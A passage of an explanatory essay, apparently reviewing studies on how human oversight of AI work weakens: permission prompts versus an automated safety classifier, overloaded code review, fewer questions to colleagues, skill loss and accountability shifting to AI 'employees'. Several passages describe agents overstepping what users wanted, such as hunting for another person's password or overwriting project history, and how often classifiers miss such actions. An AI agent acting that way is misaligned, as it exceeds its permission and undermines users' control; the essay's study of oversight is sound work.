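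The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate for developers in general. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product and comparing people with a classifier it had built. More importantly, the testers weren't working on their own code. A person who approves a destructive command in a study environment has nothing to lose and may reasonably assume the command can do no harm there. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers working with a live customer database would probably do better, though nobody has measured by how much. Even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would stop 41%, less than half of the classifier's share.

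The study environment is a weaker explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because every tester worked in it. But unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful to begin with. Still, habituation would produce a decline with repetition, and a third of the practitioners in the survey said this had happened to them.

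A high detection rate would also mean little if the classifier blocked everything. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is only about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

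Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people with riskier work may prefer to approve each step. In addition, another AI model graded the sessions.

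*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some independent evidence. In the study, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and some wrote plain-language rules in advance about what the agent could do. These rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated review. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", so they were still prompted to approve actions, and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

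### Why people reject plans and approve commands

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before acting.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts, more than actual users do. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users' settings are better evidence. About 62% of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. But some of these users may have acted sensibly by first confining the agent to an isolated machine.

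The gap between 3% and 39% partly reflects what people are rejecting. A safe plan can still be the wrong one, so people often turn a plan down to give better instructions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65% of 203 surveyed developers step in because an agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who do so because it is about to run a risky command. If plans are wrong far more often than commands are dangerous, people would reject more plans even if they read both with equal care.

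Developers probably do read plans more carefully than commands, though. A plan describes the work in the terms the developer used when she asked for it, so she can compare it with what she had in mind, whereas she first has to work out what a command does. Plans also come less often, usually before work begins, when she isn't in the middle of something else. Reading a plan for a minute can save an hour of misdirected work, while most commands she checks turn out to be harmless. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes a programmer working alone who has moved nearly all his effort to planning. He writes detailed plans, lets 20 to 30 agents run against them for hours and leaves most of the code unread, with an automated check before anything merges. Osmani warns that this approach suits somebody with no large team and no old system to maintain.

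How often people reject plans doesn't show how often they notice a dangerous step in one. Nobody has run a test for plans like the one with the 1,053 testers, planting a dangerous step and counting how many people notice it. People reviewing a plan also can't spot a danger that arises only during the work. For example, an agent that fails to log in halfway through a task might search the computer for somebody else's password, a step that would not have been in any plan.

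People who stop approving each step may still be supervising an AI agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users used automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This could be a better use of attention than clicking through prompts, as long as the user is watching when the agent needs correcting.

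The survey by Wu and colleagues is less reassuring. Of the developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The respondents were volunteers and the survey can't show cause, but the pattern remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

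### When the automated check becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless users or administrators had already chosen another setting. On 22 October it announced that most of its other apps would follow the next week for the same kinds of customer. In auto mode, a classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

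The classifier is very likely an improvement for a developer who had been clicking through prompts. By the experiment's figures, manual approval lets through 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier lets through 11%. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under manual approval. That could happen eventually, since agents can do much more when they don't have to stop, but the margin is wide. The remaining prompts should also contain a higher share of real dangers, and the search experiments suggest that this will make people more willing to refuse.

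Anthropic wrote in its earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who really did read every command. The August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. But a default most affects people who don't think about their settings, and a developer may learn only after the agent has acted that the stakes were high.

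Moving from manual approval to auto mode also changes who is responsible when a command that should have been blocked gets through. Under manual approval, a named developer clicked "allow" for each command, so she was clearly accountable on record. This was unfair, because testers in her position made the right decision about one time in seven. In auto mode, she may never have seen the command. She started the session, an administrator left the default in place, and Anthropic built the classifier and chose the default, so each can blame another.

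The classifier's typical mistake makes this worse. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some code without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. Anyone who looks for a culprit afterwards will find her vague request in the log, and it will look like permission. She could be blamed for a decision she neither made nor knew about. An employer that accepts the default should therefore decide beforehand who answers for such cases, because the record will no longer contain an approval click that seems to settle the question.

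### More code than reviewers can read

Approval prompts cover what an agent does while it works. The code it produces usually gets a second check, when a colleague reviews a "pull request" (a proposed set of changes) before it merges into the shared code. This check is under pressure because there is too much to read, which is a simpler problem than habituation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write.

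*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces this process inside one software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold.

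The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. He et al. also separated substantive reviews, which included a written comment, from silent approvals. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so 21% is a lower limit on the share of pull requests that were carefully reviewed.

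Despite these percentages, reviewers seem to have kept up their commented reviews as the number of pull requests grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. Substantive reviews rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month. But each reviewer also approved about twice as many changes without comment, and the number of pull requests that no other person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

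In a hypothetical team, ten reviewers each spend three hours a week on 100 pull requests. If the numbers of pull requests and reviewers grew at the company's rates, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 as it did there, the team could not keep reviewing as it had before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Reviewing hours available | 30 | 45 |
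| Minutes per pull request | 18 | 8.7 |
| Lines in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Seconds per line | 31 | 8.6 |

The team would need 162 hours of review a week to give each line as much time as before, nearly 11 for each of the 15 reviewers, but it has only 45. Reviewers can't close that gap by being more conscientious. The calculation may even understate the problem, because the author of a pull request used to know the code before anyone reviewed it. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code" when reviewing an agent's work. Like the analyst and her manager, the author and the reviewer may each assume that the other has read the code.

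The company cleared the backlog and overall merge times recovered because more changes bypassed substantive review, not because reviews got faster. Among pull requests that did receive a substantive review, the slowest tenth once took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

The evidence that reviewers trust AI-written code too much is mixed. At this company, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments on the work of four out of five agents than on human work, although agents' changes merged faster. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source pull requests by people working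 with AI had no review or comment from anybody else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, suggests a way to reconcile these results, which is that all pull requests seem to be getting less attention, whether or not AI was used. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-assisted and other pull requests, and a gap in review rates between the two disappeared once the analysis was weighted by contributor.

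He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, they were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The merge rate is the weakest evidence of code quality, because a lenient reviewer merges bad code as readily as good code. Reverts are better evidence, but they happen only when somebody notices a problem and chooses to undo the whole change. They don't count faults that customers live with, security holes nobody has found, or code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years. When the volume of changes triples, a stable share of reverts can still mean more failures, and reverts per developer did rise about 1.4 times. The flat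 rates are therefore evidence against a sudden disaster but only weak evidence about slow damage, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

A more favourable explanation may be that the human reviews that disappeared had never caught much, or that the AI reviewers that replaced them catch just as much. The company can't tell from its records, because they show which changes people reviewed but not what faults they would have found in the others. It could find out by having engineers carefully review a random sample of the changes that merged without human review and count the faults they find.

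## Fewer questions to colleagues and less practice

A software company can count the code reviews it has lost because its records show who commented on what, but nobody records the questions colleagues ask each other. These questions also catch errors, though few people would call them checks.

### What a question to a colleague does

In another invented case, the analyst has to check whether a supplier depends too heavily on her company's orders. The company avoids suppliers that get more than 30% of their revenue from it, because they might collapse if the orders stopped. It spent £12 million with this supplier last year, and the supplier's annual report shows revenue of £60 million. She asks an AI assistant what share of the supplier's revenue came from her company. The assistant correctly answers 20%, and she records that the supplier passes.

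A colleague in purchasing would probably have asked why she was using £60 million. That is the whole group's revenue, but the contract is with a subsidiary that takes in £24 million, so the true share is 50%. He might have added that the subsidiary's director rang him twice last winter to ask for early payment, though he never made a note of the calls. If she was the third analyst this year to use the group's figure, he would also have learned from her question that the instructions were unclear, and he could have rewritten them.

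If the analyst had asked a senior colleague, the conversation would have exposed a wrong premise, brought out unwritten knowledge and shown the colleague that something was unclear. The assistant gave her only the answer. That answer was right, so this isn't over-reliance in the sense used here. Checking the output would not have helped, because the mistake was in her question and repeating the division on a calculator would have given 20% again.

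A good AI assistant might have questioned the premise, especially if she had attached the contract. Developers interviewed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) complained that AI answered only the specific question and lacked the wider context. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, but even a better model has no access to what was said in an unrecorded phone call. Black Enterprise's *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (2026) similarly notes that experienced workers recognise exceptions and subtle warning signs that may not appear in any written procedure.

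Colleagues don't always help either. The same article reports a survey by the consultancy Adaptavist of 4,000 knowledge workers, 35% of whom said they withheld knowledge because they feared AI would replace them. The man in purchasing might also have been busy, or have believed the group's figure himself.

Questions also help the senior person who answers them, and this benefit is the easiest to overlook because the person asking doesn't notice it. Matthew Freire, managing director of the AI vendor Use.AI, argues in TechRadar's *Increased AI usage is making younger workers more afraid* that a question asked openly can reveal a misunderstanding several people share. If three analysts each ask an AI assistant in private, their employer sees three completed forms and may miss the shared misunderstanding.

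### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how questions between colleagues changed at a company whose staff adopted AI early. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code. A prominent theme was that staff now first asked Claude, the company's AI model, the questions they used to take to colleagues. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought that they got better answers and learned faster.

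Questions to colleagues may have fallen by less than the 80–90% share that goes to Claude, because the same employee also reported asking far more questions than before. Someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week might now ask fifty in total. If 85% of those go to Claude, colleagues still get seven or eight. About half of the staff said collaboration in their teams hadn't changed.

Which questions people take to AI instead of colleagues may matter more than how many. At Anthropic, people took routine questions to Claude and kept asking colleagues the ones that needed context or judgement. One of them said that the last 20% was crucial. This division of labour seems sensible, but it relies on people knowing which of their questions are hard. The analyst, for example, thought she was asking for a percentage. A wrong premise often makes a question look easier than it is, so people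 may stop asking colleagues some of the questions that most need to be challenged.

The survey also gives some evidence that staff were still checking Claude's work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it, and engineers described checking its output, especially when the stakes were high. However, Anthropic notes that some people may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no verification and others to mean light oversight. The transcripts suggest that people were stepping in less. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2, while the number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Fewer turns need not mean less checking, since an engineer may still read the finished code.

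These are self-reports from people describing their employer's product, and the survey was not anonymous. About half of the respondents answered a call on internal message channels, and the interviewees were the first 53 to respond, so people with strong opinions about Claude may be over-represented. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and the same people would probably delegate more to today's much more capable models.

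### Do most workers ask AI first?

The surveys behind several news reports in 2026 mostly measured something weaker than a habit of asking AI before colleagues, although the reports gave the impression that most workers now have that habit. The most prominent figure, 74%, comes from MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training. It surveyed nearly 22,500 adults, according to TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions*. The figure is the share of regular AI users who now take some questions to a chatbot instead of a colleague, according to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*. It therefore counts a person who does this once a week the same as one who has stopped asking colleagues anything.

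Other surveys used different questions and produced lower figures. People Matters reports on a survey by Adaptavist, Business Report's *Workers are increasingly turning to AI as their go-to teacher* covers a survey of more than 1,000 US workers, and TechRadar's *Workers are using AI to study colleagues they admire* covers a survey by Use.AI.

| What respondents said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
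| They ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague | 74% of regular AI users | FM magazine |
| They ask colleagues for second opinions less often | 59% | FM magazine |
| They interact less with colleagues | Nearly a third | People Matters |
| They have used AI instead of asking a successful colleague for advice | 31% | TechRadar |
| AI is their first stop when learning something new | Nearly a quarter | Business Report |

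The last row comes closest to "asks AI first", and it has the lowest figure. The samples differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. All the surveys rely on what people say about their own habits, and none counted actual questions. Several come from companies with something to sell. MyIQ cautioned that its findings don't establish that AI use directly weakens relationships at work. The 59% is probably the most worrying figure for checking, because asking for a second opinion is directly asking somebody to find fault.

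For *Agentic AI at work*, Adobe, which sells software for managing work, asked more than 1,000 US workers who use AI weekly where they would feel most comfortable taking an obvious question. Of these, 68% chose an AI agent and 4% chose a direct manager. Adobe concludes that workers are 17 times more likely to ask an AI agent than their manager. This overstates the result, because the survey asked about comfort, and people often ask managers questions they would rather not ask. For checking a risky idea, 43% preferred a colleague and 39% preferred AI.

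In a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers, reported by Quartz, 17% said they used AI instead of a colleague out of fear of judgement, and 16% to avoid the friction of working with someone. Some of those workers would otherwise have asked nobody, so their use of AI didn't replace a question to a colleague and may have prevented a mistake.

But the same preference can make it harder to ask a person. In another Use.AI survey, 49% of 10,417 workers said that colleagues or managers expected them to consult AI before asking a question. Centrum.cz's *AI vytvořila v práci nový strach. Zaměstnanci radši předstírají, že všechno vědí* adds that 37% had pretended at work in the past six months to know something they didn't understand, and that 58% of those then checked the answer in private. The article notes that the survey doesn't show that people ask fewer questions. One Anthropic employee disliked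 how often colleagues responded with "have you asked Claude?" Where that is the usual reply, people have a good reason not to ask colleagues questions that seem easy.

### When the recipient has to do the checking

If the analyst doesn't check a summary before she sends it, the people who receive it have to check it or do without. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) studied this from the recipient's side at Microsoft. They interviewed 22 employees and surveyed 1,534 in July and August 2026. In one open question, they asked what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches the respondent, and 991 people gave usable answers.

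Of these, 64% said that the sender should read and verify the work first. Another common complaint, from 19%, was that colleagues saved themselves effort by leaving respondents to verify claims, get through needless length or redo the work. One respondent said a co-worker had AI summarise a document the respondent had written, then asked them whether the summary was correct. Another objected to colleagues who, instead of reviewing code themselves, ran a generic AI review that the respondent could have run.

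Fourteen people objected specifically to using labels to ask recipients to verify AI-generated content. One compared this to "subcontracting the work". Labelling content this way is honest, but it leaves the checking to someone who is often less able to do it. The analyst has the annual report open and knows what she asked the assistant, while her readers have only the summary.

Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes, and she sends the summary to five people and asks them to verify it. If all five do, they spend 100 minutes to save her 20. If each assumes that one of the others will, nobody checks it, and she can still say that she warned them. It would be more useful to write that she had compared the revenue figures with the annual report but hadn't checked the section on lawsuits, so that her readers would know where to look. About 5% of respondents wanted senders to say what they had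 and hadn't checked.

When recipients have no direct sign that the sender took care, they look for indirect ones. Fifteen per cent of respondents complained about visibly unreviewed output or took stock phrasing and formatting as signs that nobody had read the text. Style is a poor guide to accuracy, because a sender can remove the stock phrases without correcting a wrong revenue figure, or verify every number and keep the assistant's wording.

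The percentages count people who raised a subject in answer to an open question. The 14 complaints about labels therefore don't show that they are rare, and the 64% doesn't show how many people verify their own work before sending it. Only about one in ten of the 20,000 employees invited responded, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. One respondent admitted putting work through AI like everyone else because the company told them to, so laziness isn't always the explanation.

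Recipients elsewhere report the same problem. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. Of those surveyed, 38% said they had received some, and they estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Averaged over all the workers in the survey, that is about 1.3 hours each, or less than 1% of a 160-hour month. The lost time is real but modest, and the estimate relies on recipients' memories and their guesses about which work came from AI. People also sent each other poor work before AI, and the figures don't show how much of the problem is new.

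It is also unclear how much AI output people pass on unread. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI, a research organisation, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, but some of those people will have read every line and found nothing to correct.

### How lost practice weakens checking

A person who checks AI output can find an error only if she knows enough to recognise it. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude effectively requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose if they rely on it too much. One engineer explained that a person who tracks down a difficult fault by hand also reads documents and code unrelated to the fault, and so learns how the system works. When Claude goes straight to the fault, she doesn't learn this. Another engineer worried less about being unable to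 write code alone than about being unable to use AI safely. This is a serious concern at Anthropic because the company also uses its models in safety work.

In the simple model of checking, lost practice lowers d, the chance that a check finds the error, and a small drop can end checking altogether. Suppose 4% of the analyst's summaries contain an error and each error she misses costs her £500. A check that finds 80% of errors is worth £16 to her and costs £15 of her time, so she makes it. If she gets rusty and would find only 70%, the check is worth £14, so she stops checking and loses the practice that might have restored her skill. The errors that get through then rise from 0.8 to 4 per 100 summaries.

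The best experimental evidence that AI use can reduce learning comes from Shen and Tamkin's Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 software developers, mostly junior, who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

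The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The "17% lower" in the summary is a gap in percentage points; the AI group's average was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which reviewers of AI-written code also have to do. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

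Shen and Tamkin suspect that the developers without AI learned more because they encountered and had to resolve more errors. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately. The trial does establish that access to the assistant lowered scores on average, because participants were assigned to groups at random. Each group had only 26 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A rough calculation from the reported figures puts the true gap between about 4 and 30 points.

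The quiz came straight after the tasks and covered something new to everyone, so the trial can't show whether the gap lasts or whether people lose skills they already have. The developers were also told to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to hand over the coding.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study of doctors in Poland that bears more directly on lost skill. The doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Their clinics introduced an AI system that flags adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, but it was available only on some days. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations they performed without AI was 22.4%, which means they detected adenomas in 60 fewer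 patients per 1,000 examined.

This was an observational study, so the doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. For example, if staff tended to use the system mainly for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate without it would fall even if the doctors' skills had not changed. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

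Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers suggest that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Three months is a short time in which to lose an ability built up over 2,000 examinations, so reduced attention seems at least as likely an explanation. Doctors who had only become less attentive could correct that immediately, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill.

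A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, provides some evidence for longer periods. It looked at a group of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than ten years. Scientific American reports that by the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

These studies all measured what people could do without AI, not how well they check its output. The argument that checking suffers too depends on both tasks using the same skills. That seems right for a programmer looking for a fault in AI-written code, and for a doctor who has to notice the adenoma that the system failed to flag.

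Some engineers at Anthropic weren't worried about losing coding skills. One said that "getting rusty" matters only if coding returns to the way it was before AI, and another said the skills could come back if needed. They may be right about writing code by hand. Where automated checks do better than people, as the classifier did with dangerous commands, people may not need the skill for checking either. But a team that plans to rely on human review needs reviewers who can already find errors, because relearning the skill after an error gets through would be too late.

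### Using AI without learning less

The Trio trial also provides the main evidence that AI does not always prevent learning. The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of the developers by how they used the assistant. Anthropic reports the following results.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
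| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Weighted by group size, the first three groups had an average score of about 69%, slightly higher than the developers who had no AI. The other three averaged about 33%. Developers who asked the assistant to find errors took the longest, even longer than those without AI, and scored lowest.

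These differences don't prove that asking for explanations protects learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and skill formation, rightly calls the comparison between patterns descriptive, because it randomly assigned who had the assistant but not how they used it. Developers who were more curious, or who already understood more, may have asked better questions and might have scored well anyway. The 86% comes from two people. Still, the pattern agrees with the offloading study by Padmakumar and colleagues, in which a few developers used AI heavily and understood their code well.

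Staff at Anthropic reported effects in both directions. Some said they learned faster because they could try out more ideas, or could now work in areas they would once have avoided. A senior engineer, who already knew what a good answer looked like, thought someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving. To stay in practice, a few staff sometimes did tasks by hand that they knew Claude could do. This takes little time and may well help, though the study didn't test it.

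*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that nobody has shown AI to erode skill formation across the population, and that existing measurements can't determine whether it does. Records of AI use show what people produced with it but not what they can do alone. Fan proposes linking those records, with users' consent, to independent tests of ability, while varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. Such a study could test whether the better scores in the table came from how people used the assistant or from differences between the people.

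There is also no direct comparison between the assistant and the colleague it replaces. The developers without AI worked from written instructions and the web, and Anthropic leaves open whether AI help affects learning differently from human help. A colleague who takes over and fixes the fault may teach a junior developer as little as an assistant that writes the code. But the colleague would know that the junior developer hadn't understood the fix, and could go through it with her the next day.

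## How responsibility moves to the tool, a superior or a supplier

Some companies now give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. A manager who receives its work may then see herself as its supervisor rather than as the user of a tool. Supervisors can regard a mistake as somebody else's, so part of her responsibility may shift to the agent even before a mistake occurs.

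### Calling the AI an employee

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether presenting AI as an employee changes how well managers check its work and whom they hold accountable for it. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation chart or workflow chart. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, mentions a company with one such agent, named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

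In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles gives the example of people who find a mistake in their own spreadsheet. They think they made the mistake, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually believe that Steve had made it.

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. The other two groups read that the drafts came from an employee who reported to them, either an AI called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex. The documents were identical in all three groups.

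Across all 813 managers, the AI employee label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers who read about the AI tool caught 41% of the errors on average, and those who read about ALEX-3 did about as well. But the label seemed to affect managers whose firms already list AI agents on a chart. The table gives the results for that subgroup. Its last column shows the average for the AI tool plus the estimated effect of the label.

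| Managers whose firms list AI agents on a chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a further review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

Wiles and colleagues highlight a fall of about 16% in the accuracy score, which combines the share of errors that a manager found with the share of her flags that were right. Requests for a further review rose by 22 percentage points, or 44%.

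Managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and anyone else. When the AI was called an "employee", they gave themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI about 8 more.

The managers shifted responsibility upward when they requested further review, because they left another reviewer to decide whether a document was good enough. The analyst did much the same when she left the supplier's revenue figure for her manager to check. But the managers weren't blaming their superiors, since the share of accountability they gave to leaders fell slightly.

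It is less clear that managers asked for another review to avoid work. Wiles told HCAMag that they were "kicking it down the road" because they felt the work was already not their job. But nearly everyone asked for a further review when it was free, so the experiment attached stakes to the request. Managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Since managers caught well under half on average, asking was usually the right choice. A manager who knows her review was poor should ask for another, so the worrying part of the result is that her review was worse to begin with.

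### How far to trust the subgroup result

The estimates for this subgroup are imprecise because it is small. If 23% of the managers in the experiment worked at firms with AI agents on an organisation chart, the subgroup had about 187 managers, and only about 60 of them read that the documents came from an AI employee. The reported standard errors can be used to calculate rough 95% intervals for how much larger the label's effects were in these firms than elsewhere.

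| How the label's effect differed in firms with AI agents on a chart | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy | −0.08 | −0.16 to −0.01 |
| Requests for a further review | +25 points | +8 to +42 |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | −10 points | −20 to 0 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | +7 points | −1 to +14 |

The increase in requests for review is the best supported of these results. The shift in accountability is the least supported, as it is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

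Testing several subgroups also raises the chance of finding an effect by luck. Wiles and colleagues split their results by organisation chart, daily AI use, industry and company size, and four outcomes appear in every split, which makes 16 comparisons. If the label had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one met the usual 5% significance threshold. The comparisons aren't independent, however. The increase in review requests (p of about 0.004 by the same rough method) is harder to attribute to luck than the drop in accuracy (p of about 0.03).

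Researchers can guard against chance findings by registering their comparisons in advance. The team's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes. The public record doesn't include a comparison by organisation chart, although the detailed analysis plan, which isn't public, may do so. In the theory's favour, the managers answered the question about their firm's chart before the experiment began, so the label can't have influenced their answers. It also makes sense that the label "AI employee" would mean more to managers who already have one.

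Wiles and colleagues also compare the AI employee with the human employee instead of the AI tool, and find the same pattern in firms that list AI agents on their organisation chart. This check adds less than it seems to, because it uses the same statistical model with a different baseline, so the key estimates are identical. The model assumes that being in such a firm makes the same difference to managers who read about a tool as to those who read about a human. Separate estimates for the human label do suggest that the pattern is specific to AI, because managers in these firms did slightly better when they thought Alex was a person.

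The three descriptions also differed in more than the label, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "employee". Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 was said to have joined the team six months earlier. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than one that had been in use for six months. This difference can't explain why the label mattered only in some firms, unless managers who already work with AI agents pay more attention to how long one has been in use.

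Summaries for business readers leave out most of these qualifications. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but omits that this was true only of a minority. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, several of whom worked on the experiment, write that it showed humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust. But in the March 2026 draft of the paper, the evidence about trust comes from correlations in the survey, and labelling AI an employee had no clear effect on managers' worries about their jobs.

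The paper is preliminary, and its subgroup finding is best treated as a credible hypothesis to test in a larger experiment. But a company that already lists AI agents on its organisation chart has some reason to worry now, and Wiles's suggested precaution of naming a human owner for each agent takes little effort.

### When an AI partner makes the human look more responsible

Experiments published the same year seem to show the reverse. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people to read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The second member was either an AI system or another employee. An internal investigation then found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Nothing in the story indicated which member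 was at fault.

Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being the human employee, and in others they judged somebody else in that role. The table shows how many points they gave the employee.

| Study | Participants | Who they judged | Partner was an AI | Partner was a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
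| 2, serious harm | 602 across both versions | Somebody else | About 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | | Somebody else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | 601 across both versions | Themselves | 56 | 45 |
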